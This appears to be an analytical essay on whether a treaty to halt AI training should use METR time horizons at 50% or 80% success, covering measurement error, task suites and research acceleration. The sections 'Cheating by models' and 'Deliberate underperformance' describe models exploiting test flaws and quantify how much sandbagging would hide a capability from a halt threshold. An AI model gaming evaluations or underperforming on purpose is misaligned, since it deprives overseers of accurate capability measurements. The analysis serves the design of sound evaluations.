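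When checking takes as long as the work itself, an agent saves time only if its results are accepted unchecked. If each error later does damage worth L times the labour saved, using the agent is worthwhile only if its success rate is above 1 − 1/L. An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore worth using unchecked if the damage from an error is less than twice the value of the labour saved, and one with an 80% success rate if it is less than five times that value.

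The METR note on the limits of time horizons says that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. On the arithmetic above, 98% is the break-even rate when an error costs fifty times the labour saved, and a mistake in a safety system could easily cost that much.

Horizons at 98% success would be much shorter than the published ones. Extending METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, gives a 98% horizon of about eight minutes. At a doubling time of 129 days, models would reach a given task length at 98% about two and a half years after they reached it at 50%. But the eight-minute figure is an extrapolation, and a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives about five minutes.

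In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to the alarm that followed METR's result for Mythos Preview. He called 50% an arbitrary and low bar, and wrote that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". He argued that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at that level but had plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%.

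This is a good objection to the idea that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace an employee for two days. It is a weaker argument for a later halt, because many attackers don't need an employee's reliability. It also doesn't favour an 80% threshold, since an unchecked agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time still fails most ten-step projects. One reader replied to Marcus that an agent with a 50% success rate can transform research in which a person reviews every result, but would be a disaster in a product that sends its output straight to customers. The reader said such products need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

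### Physical weapons work

In physical weapons work, a failed attempt can waste weeks of labour and materials that are hard to replace. Repeated purchases can also attract attention. An agent would mostly give instructions that people or machines carry out, and an error might appear only when they test the finished product.

Suppose a project has five stages, takes six weeks, and allows only one test at the end. If each stage succeeds 50% of the time, the whole project takes an average of 32attempts, or nearly four years, to succeed. At 80% per stage, it takes about three attempts, or a little over four months. The 80% level fits this kind of harm best, because the difference in time could decide whether a small group finishes at all.

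The difference shrinks if the group can test each stage separately. With five equal stages and a reliable test after each, the project would take 12 weeks on average at 50% success and 7.5 weeks at 80%. A state with enough money could also run several attempts at once.

Time horizons on software tasks may be a poor guide to physical work. The METR note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A treaty that relied on software tasks could therefore be wrong about physical capabilities by much more than the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons.

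### What OpenAI and Google measured in their own research

AI research is especially relevant to a halt threshold because the two-month proposal is meant to identify when an agent can do a meaningful unit of that research. OpenAI's September 2026 post describes research as a process in which a failure at any stage can delay the rest. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch faults during training, and add successful ideas to the main training run.

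Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the count could miss errors that nobody had noticed.

In the November update, OpenAI found that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a project needed one monitoring task, one launch and one piece of code for running models, and the results were independent, an agent would complete all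 three alone about 7% of the time.

The choice between 50% and 80% success can change both the estimated horizon and how fast it grows. The earlier fit to OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. On these estimates, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months.

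The 80% estimates are more sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

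In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the 80% level to argue that AI is far less capable in real work than on tests. Naam puts the 80% horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. If Google's success curve is as shallow as the one fitted to OpenAI's October figures, Google's 50% horizon is roughly an hour and a quarter.

Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The prediction for OpenAI is about nine hours, 33 times as long as its figure, and the prediction for Google is about six hours, 41 times as long as its figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

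Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Messier tasks could explain the rest. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a test horizon as a measure of office work, but it doesn't show that either scale is wrong. Naam's conclusion about slow growth also depends on using 80% success, because the fitted 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend.

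Google's own conclusion fits a short horizon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after an 11-week investigation, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

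People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Unreliable help can still be valuable. In a podcast episode about the investigation, Luisa Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that the company found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If one idea in ten works and a test quickly identifies it, the nine failures may matter little, and the relevant measure is then any-of-k success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works.

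The same is true of routine tasks if failures are easy to find. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and instructing the agent and checking its work take half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time per task falls to about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If automatic tests cut the half hour to six minutes, the work goes 1.7 times as fast. An 80% success rate would make the work 2.7 times as fast even without those tests, but the agent already saves time at much lower success rates.

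Speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the estimated doubling of progress. They may have overestimated their gains, or progress may still be limited by experiments, decisions and other work that AI speeds up less. According to the METR note, halving the number of human interventions doesn't necessarily halve the human work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

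Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Ord argues that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, and that allowing for the resulting jump in ability gives a speed-up of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied more on the redacted evidence than on those scores. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

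The companies' results don't establish that research can double in speed while 80% horizons on real tasks stay near 16 minutes, because no company has publicly shown both. Anthropic has not published success rates by task length in comparable detail, so its agents may be more reliable than OpenAI's. OpenAI has published those rates but has not reported a comparable doubling of progress. Its internal capability index rose by 16.4 points in a year, compared with 14 a year on Epoch's index, but TechRadar points out that the two indexes combine different tests.

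The more cautious conclusion is that research can speed up before agents are reliable enough to do it alone. METR's investigation supports this because it found the acceleration at a company where people still choose the work and make the most important contributions. It is unknown how short the 80% horizon can be while this happens. A halt threshold set at 80% success on real research tasks could therefore be reached after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

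### Research without supervision

Fully unsupervised research would remove the people who now catch many of the failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks would complete only about 1% of projects made up of twenty unchecked tasks. If automatic checks caught 90% of errors and the agent retried each task until it passed, it would complete 61%. If the checks caught 99%, even an agent that succeeds at 50% of its tasks would complete 82%. Whether unsupervised research needs the 80% level therefore depends on how much of the work a machine can check.

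Some AI research work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs or whether a change to the training method improves a test score. Other work is harder to judge. METR (2025) gives the quality of documentation as an example, and adds that agents may do better on automatically graded tasks partly because developers train them on such tasks. The choice of a research question is probably even harder to grade.

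AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that shows what can go wrong when agents have to make these judgements. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to answer them. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them based on poor data, and both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

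The agents' own reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continued in unpromising directions. Even a check that catches every error can't rescue a project like this, because trying again doesn't fix the errors. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach.

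Human judgement also remained important in developing OpenAI's latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

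Unsupervised research can also cause harm by failing. An agent might make a more capable model but overlook a flaw in the new model's safeguards, and its 80% horizon on capability research would be a poor measure of that risk. When deciding whether to let agents work without supervision, it is more useful to know how often they make a serious safety error that every check misses. Avoiding such errors only 80% of the time would be a very low standard.

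*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of how AI could take over AI research, describes the length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability. A higher level than 50% makes sense for a forecast of when AI replaces programmers, because a company whose agents fail half the time still needs people to find and repair the failures.

For such long-range forecasts, the assumed pace of progress can matter far more than the gap of about eleven months between the 50% and 80% levels. According to the METR note, changing only the assumption in AI Futures' model about how quickly successive doublings get easier can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

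## Which level can be measured more accurately?

The 50% horizon can be measured more precisely when the test suite has plenty of tasks beyond what the agent can do. Once an agent succeeds at roughly a quarter of the longest tasks, the 80% horizon becomes more precise, and the leading models passed that point in early 2026. Faulty tasks bias the 80% horizon more, while cheating by models probably biases the 50% horizon more.

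### METR's reasons for leading with 50%

METR's stated reasons for leading with 50% are arguments against very high levels, and they apply only weakly to 80%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The result would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels anyway, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

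Kwa and colleagues write that measuring a horizon at any success rate requires many tasks of about the horizon's length that the agent completes at about that rate. Extending METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview puts the model's 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 37% chance of passing a hundred independent runs without a failure, so a hundred runs are hardly enough to distinguish it from an agent with a 98% success rate. One broken task in a hundred would roughly double the 99% agent's apparent failure rate.

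The extra cost of measuring 80% is much smaller. If runs are independent and the suite has equally many tasks in every doubling of length, well beyond the horizon in both directions, the variance of the estimated horizon (on a logarithmic scale) at success rate p is proportional to:

1 + (3/π²) × (ln(p/(1 − p)))²

The 50% horizon needs the fewest tasks to measure to a given precision. To measure the other horizons as precisely, an evaluator would need about 1.6 times as many tasks at 80%, 3.6 times as many at 95% and 7.4 times as many at 99%.

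### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the test, such as a missing file or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. If 5% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent's measured success rate is 95% of its true rate. The measured rate then falls to 80% at a length where the true rate is 84.2%, so the measured 80% horizon is too short. The table shows the size of this error for a success curve with a slope of 0.8, and how long it would delay a halt if horizons double every 129 days.

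| Level | True success rate at the measured horizon | Error in the horizon | Delay to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.6% | 12% too short | 25 days |
| 80% | 84.2% | 30% too short | 67 days |
| 90% | 94.7% | 58% too short | 161 days |
| 99% | none | no horizon exists | no halt |

False failures distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. A sound test would record few failures at the 80% level, so a small number of false ones makes a large difference. At 99%, false failures keep the measured success rate below the required level, however capable the agent is.

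If graders wrongly fail 5% of good results and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, the errors cancel out at 50% success, but the 80% horizon is still 24% too short. Scoring errors matter most for work that people have to grade. When Kwa and colleagues had solutions to METR's own programming issues scored by hand, the correlations were 88% to 91% for the maintainers' scores but only 50% to 60% for the contractors' scores.

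Long, realistic tasks often need this kind of grading. In one task from METR's November 2026 revision, models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America, the staff judged none of the designs useful.

METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so failures on very easy tasks can change its estimates for much longer ones. The curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, and a failure where it predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure where it predicts 50%. A few such failures therefore flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon.

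METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall at 50%, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. For such a model, failures caused by faults in short tasks could trigger a 50% threshold too early and an 80% threshold too late.

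### When models outgrow the suite

Finding the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50% requires tasks that it mostly fails. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it warned that the suite still had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

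The 80% horizon is shorter, so it still falls in a range with many tasks. About 130 tasks are between one minute and eight hours long, some shorter and some longer than Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Few tasks are close to its 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, and almost none are much longer.

With METR's curve, which horizon can be measured more precisely depends on how far the suite's tasks extend past the agent's 50% horizon. Suppose that, when they extend far enough, the upper bound on an agent's 50% horizon is four times the lower bound. The ratio for its 80% horizon is then 5.7. If the suite has no tasks longer than the agent's 50% horizon, the ratios are 21 at 50% and 7.1 at 80%. The two levels are equally precise when the agent succeeds at about 23% of the longest tasks. With a slope of 0.8 and a longest task of 30 hours, this happens when the agent's 50% horizon is about six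 and a half hours.

In METR's published intervals, the level that is measured more precisely changes at almost the same point. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, then refitting the curve. The table lists the six recent models in order of their 50% horizons and shows the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound for each 95% interval.

| Model | 50% horizon | Upper/lower bound at 50% | Upper/lower bound at 80% |
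|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 h | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Neither level can be measured precisely enough to time a halt closely. If time horizons double every 129 days, the interval around Mythos Preview's horizon covers more than eleven months of progress at 50% and almost nine at 80%. Testing more models would not help much, because Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, for example, every model's horizon will be overestimated.

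Measurements at the 80% level may have become more accurate for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so a small change in an agent's success rate within that range can change its horizon a lot. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fell within that range, but those of the six models in the table are all longer than 30 minutes.

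Adding longer tasks can make the 50% horizon the more accurately measured of the two again. Before METR enlarged its suite and corrected its fitting procedure, the upper bound of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% interval was eleven times the lower bound, compared with 3.9 times now. METR's November suite has much longer tasks, although Kinniment and colleagues still warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length as steadily as it has so far. If difficulty levels off again among tasks of several weeks, both horizons will be hard to measure at that length.

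A treaty that raises the required success rate to 80% can make use of the plentiful short tasks only if it also lowers the task length. Measuring against a threshold of two working months requires tasks of about two months, whether the success rate is 50% or 80%. A threshold of 60 hours at 80% is roughly equivalent to two months at 50%, but it requires tasks of only around 60 hours, which are far easier to build and to time people on.

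### Choices in the analysis

METR's March 2026 note tested how much the horizons depend on its methods. The table shows the main results for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fitting mistake | down by up to 20% | generally up |
| Using other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | down by perhaps 30% (0% to 60%) | up by perhaps 20% (0% to 50%) |
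| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | down by 10% to 15% | smaller effect |
| Leaving out public tasks | mostly within 5% to 10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | larger changes, usually down |

The fitting mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting the mistake steepens the curves and brings the two horizons closer together, as do most of the other changes.

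Errors in task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Long tasks wrongly recorded as short lower the 80% horizon.

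To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes. This would reduce the ratio between the two horizons from an unusual ten to about six, like that of most other models. METR cautions against relying on these figures, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon.

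METR's task lengths are another source of error because they come only from successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

The 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does, which counts against using it. For Opus 4.6, reasonable curves give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. At 129 days per doubling, that is about two and a half months of progress at 50% and just over four at 80%. But the limited set of tasks creates much more uncertainty for the same model, a factor of 11.4 at 50% and 6.3 at 80%, and METR regards task selection as the most important source of uncertainty. Negotiators can agree on a curve in advance, but reducing the error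 from a small suite requires more and longer tasks.

The best choice might be a curve with the same slope for every model. In METR's tests, it best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures, although their own more flexible models did better still. A common slope would also make an 80% threshold at one task length identical to a 50% threshold at a longer one. For Opus 4.6, after the adjustment for noise, METR's version of this curve gives 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.2.

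### Cheating by models

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which an agent may have exploited a flaw in the test. Several people then decide whether to change the score. Cheating therefore makes the published horizon too long only when they miss it or disagree about what counts as cheating.

How runs with cheating are scored can matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The longest is at least 24 times the shortest. At 129 days per doubling, that gap represents more than 19 months of progress, compared with about 11 months between a 50% and an 80% threshold. A threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, would have triggered a halt under only one of the three scoring rules.

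Cheating could distort either the 50% or the 80% horizon more, depending on which tasks it happens on. According to METR's risk report, at least 16% of successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. If the share were 16% and reviewers had missed them all, a measured success rate of 50% on those tasks would really be 42%, and at a slope of 0.8 the 50% horizon would look 1.5 times as long as it is.

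If agents cheat in the same share of the runs they would otherwise fail at every task length, the 80% horizon looks only about 1.3 times its true length, because agents that would fail fewer runs have fewer chances to cheat. If instead 16% of successes were illegitimate at every length, the 80% horizon would look 2.3 times its true length. The first assumption seems more realistic, since an agent has less to gain from cheating on a task it can do. Cheating therefore probably distorts the 50% horizon more, and tends to trigger a halt too early.

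### Deliberate underperformance

If a halt depends on a test result, a developer that wants to continue training has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. The 80% horizon is easier to lower this way, for the same reason that faulty tasks distort it more. At a slope of 0.8, a model must fail about 21% of the runs it could have passed to halve its measured 50% horizon, but only about 8.5% to halve its 80% horizon. The lower failure rate is harder to distinguish from ordinary unreliability. A model that fails more than 20% of the runs it could have passed has no measurable 80% horizon.

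The 50% horizon becomes easier to manipulate when it approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks, because a few tasks then largely determine the result. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the 34 public tasks, mostly because the model had scored high on five of them. A suite with many long tasks would make the 50% horizon more precise and harder to manipulate.

An evaluator can also get a low result that the developer did not intend. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks preparing the agent software for each of two models and made only minimal changes for the others. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound because better preparation can greatly improve performance. Evaluators would have to rule out limited preparation as the cause before accusing anyone of cheating on a treaty.

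Commercial pressure discourages developers from making a model seem less capable than it is. They use test scores to attract customers and investors, and a product that fails more often loses sales. This gives some protection to the 80% level in particular, because many customers need dependable results. If a model did much better for its users than in the official test, outsiders could notice the difference.

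That pressure is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, since no customer sees how well it works. It could also be too weak for a public model if a halt would hurt the developer more than a disappointing score would. In either case, evaluators would need direct access to the model and to records of how it was used. In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies provided access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning, which could help reveal deliberate failures.

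Participation was voluntary, however, and METR let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced this arrangement. A treaty would have to remove the option to withdraw silently, because a developer could otherwise use it to keep an unwelcome result from appearing, without needing to underperform.

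## Should a treaty cite one level, both, or another measure?

Citing both levels changes the date of a halt only if the slope of the success curve varies between models. The slope does vary, but with METR's recent figures and matched task lengths, the two levels would trigger a halt at most a little over three months apart. The date can depend as much on whether the treaty requires a single model to cross both thresholds, and on whether evaluators must compare a threshold with their best estimate of a model's horizon or with one end of its confidence interval.

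### When a second level adds nothing

Citing both levels would add nothing to a treaty if every model's 50% horizon were the same multiple of its 80% horizon. If that multiple were six, any model that reached eight hours at 50% success would reach 80 minutes at 80% at the same moment, so the second threshold would never change the outcome. Adding a 90% or a 10% threshold wouldn't help either, because a shared slope would let evaluators calculate every horizon from any one of them.

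This redundancy argument applies only when the task lengths match the ratio. On the trend used earlier, models would reach eight hours at 80% success about eleven months after reaching eight hours at 50%.

The argument also fails to the extent that slopes vary between models. If task length doubles every 129 days, a line of models with Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3 would reach 80 minutes at 80% success about 100 days after reaching eight hours at 50%. A line with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio of 4.3 would reach 80 minutes at 80% about 60 days before reaching eight hours at 50%.

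### Four models and two thresholds

METR's figures for four models released between February and April 2026 produce every possible combination.

| Model | 50% horizon | Crosses 8 hours at 50%? | 80% horizon | Crosses 80 minutes at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | yes | 70 min | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | no | 90 min | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 h | yes | 3.1 h | yes |
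| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | no | 54 min | no |

If crossing either threshold is enough, three of the four models trigger a halt, the first released in February. If a model has to cross both, only Mythos Preview does, in April. But a treaty might require a halt "when both thresholds have been crossed" without specifying that the same model must cross both. Opus 4.6 had crossed one and Gemini 3.1 Pro the other by the end of February, so a party could argue that the halt was due then, two months before any single model crossed both.

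The delay before publication makes the difference larger. METR's update log shows that it added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April and Mythos Preview on 8 May. On the current figures for these four models, Opus 4.6 would have triggered a 50% threshold in February, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have triggered an 80% threshold nearly eight weeks later, although both models came out in the same month.

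Part of the pattern may be noise. For Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the 95% intervals include the threshold at both levels, so any of the three could belong in another row. With METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths, Opus 4.6 has horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 76 minutes at 80%, and crosses neither threshold. The models' ranking is somewhat less uncertain than the overlapping intervals imply, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen all their horizons together.

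According to tdko, the leading models also differed by success level before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 led at 80%.

For these four models, the choice between 50% and 80% success makes no difference to which ones trigger a halt, but the choice between the two ends of the confidence interval does. If the lower end must pass the threshold, only Mythos Preview triggers a halt, at both 50% (8.5 hours) and 80% (96 minutes). If it is enough for the upper end to pass, all four models trigger one at both levels. A treaty that names a success rate should therefore also name a confidence level.

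### Comparing the possible texts

Drafters have at least six options. The table uses the same pair of thresholds for the first four.

| Text | Models that trigger a halt | Risk of halting late | Risk of halting early | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% alone | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Misses a model that is dependable on shorter tasks | A few lucky results on long tasks | Cheating, shortage of long tasks |
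| 80% alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mythos Preview | Misses a model that sometimes completes very long tasks | A model that is dependable only on short tasks | Faulty tasks, deliberate failures |
| Either | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mythos Preview | Lowest of these four | Highest of these four | Whether a lone crossing is real |
| Both | Mythos Preview | Highest of these four | Lowest of these four | Whether one model must cross both |
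| Inspect at 8 hours at 50%, halt at 8 hours at 80% | None (inspection starts with Opus 4.6) | Months of further training, under inspection | Low | What inspectors may order |
| Separate levels for separate harms | Depends on new tests | Low for harms with a good test | Adds up across the tests | One for each harm |

The "either" and "both" rules also respond differently to measurement error. If a model's true horizons lay exactly on the two thresholds and the errors were independent, the "either" rule would halt training 75% of the time and the "both" rule 25%. The real difference is smaller because evaluators estimate both horizons from the same curve, so the errors are partly correlated.

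Deliberate underperformance is a stronger reason to avoid the "both" rule, because a developer could escape it by pushing only one horizon below its threshold. On METR's curve, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would drop below 80 minutes if the model deliberately failed about 10% of the runs it could have passed. To escape the "either" rule, its 50% horizon would also have to drop below eight hours. That would require failing about 23% of those runs, which evaluators are more likely to notice.

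Which error is worse depends on what happens after a late halt. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, argues that containing dangerous capabilities once a model has them may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the model would cost far less. That favours the "either" rule. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme in which all leading developers pause when one company's model fails a set of tests. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to catch every dangerous model, and they don't settle how to balance the two.

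Some disputes arise whichever success level a treaty cites. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR tested in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. It rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR excluded seven tasks it considered problematic, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted cheating as success. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication, a condition that a treaty could hardly allow.

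A model may also have no usable figure. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol all exceed eight hours, but METR considers none of them robust, and Metavert notes that METR gave no 80% figure. Under an 80% threshold or the "both" rule, training would continue because there would be no 80% figure to trigger a halt. The treaty therefore needs a rule for missing results. It could adapt one from If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty article on limits to training compute. Under that article, a party that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the approval of an international agency. Under a similar rule, a developer whose model can't be scored would have to stop training its successor until an evaluator produced a figure.

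### Inspection before a halt

The draft by Scher and colleagues already sets two compute limits, with training runs monitored above the lower one and banned above the higher one. Even the smallest monitored run would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to start one by accident. The agency's staff may examine training data during monitored runs, subject to restrictions, and their findings help the agency adjust the limits.

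A treaty could use both levels in stages, starting inspections when a model reaches a given task length at 50% success and requiring a halt when one reaches it at 80%. With an eight-hour threshold, inspections would have started with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours. On the trend, that would have happened around October. Inspectors would have about eight months before the halt, but by then the best model's 50% horizon would be about 45 hours. Anyone worried about harms that succeed through repeated attempts would consider a halt at that point late.

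The length of the warning also depends on how steeply the leading model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A treaty could avoid this by setting two task lengths at the same success rate, a shorter one that triggers inspection and a longer one that halts training. If the task length models can handle doubles every 129 days, six months' notice requires inspection to begin at three eighths of the halting length, which is three hours at 50% success if training stops at eight. However, progress comes in jumps, so one unusually good model could cross both lengths at once.

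### Separate levels for separate harms

Separate levels for different harms would fit the evidence best. A treaty could set a low success rate for attacks that people can easily repeat, a high rate for long projects with no checks along the way, and a rate for self-replication that covers the whole process. Each level would need its own task suite, and a suite of software tasks can't cover all three.

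More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If five tests each had a 10% chance of wrongly triggering a halt in a given year, and the errors were independent, at least one would do so in 41% of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises two further problems with restricting named capabilities. Nobody has a definition of capability levels that withstands attempts to evade it, and countries may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. Such limits could, however, describe the danger itself instead of a proxy for it.

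### Success within a budget

Evaluators could instead measure the longest task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing at least once within a fixed budget of attempts or money. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, and it can reverse a ranking based on success per attempt. Suppose an attacker has $2,000 and attempts are independent. An agent that costs $400 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time gets five attempts and has a 92% chance of at least one success. An agent that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 15% of the time gets twenty attempts and has a 96% chance.

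Repeated failures on the same task make the real gain smaller. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a rough ceiling for that gain. METR imagined a composite agent that does as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The composite's 50% horizon was about ten hours, 3.7 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about eight months of progress at 129 days per doubling. METR warns that this figure is biased upwards, because the composite uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after seeing the results, and some successes may involve cheating. Nobody could build an agent that good with one attempt per task, but an attacker who tries several models and can recognise success might achieve some of the gain.

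Letting one attempt run longer helped less. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had used until then, and found only modest gains beyond five million. It also warns that comparing token counts across models can mislead. A treaty would do better to fix the number of attempts and let evaluators check that each has enough tokens.

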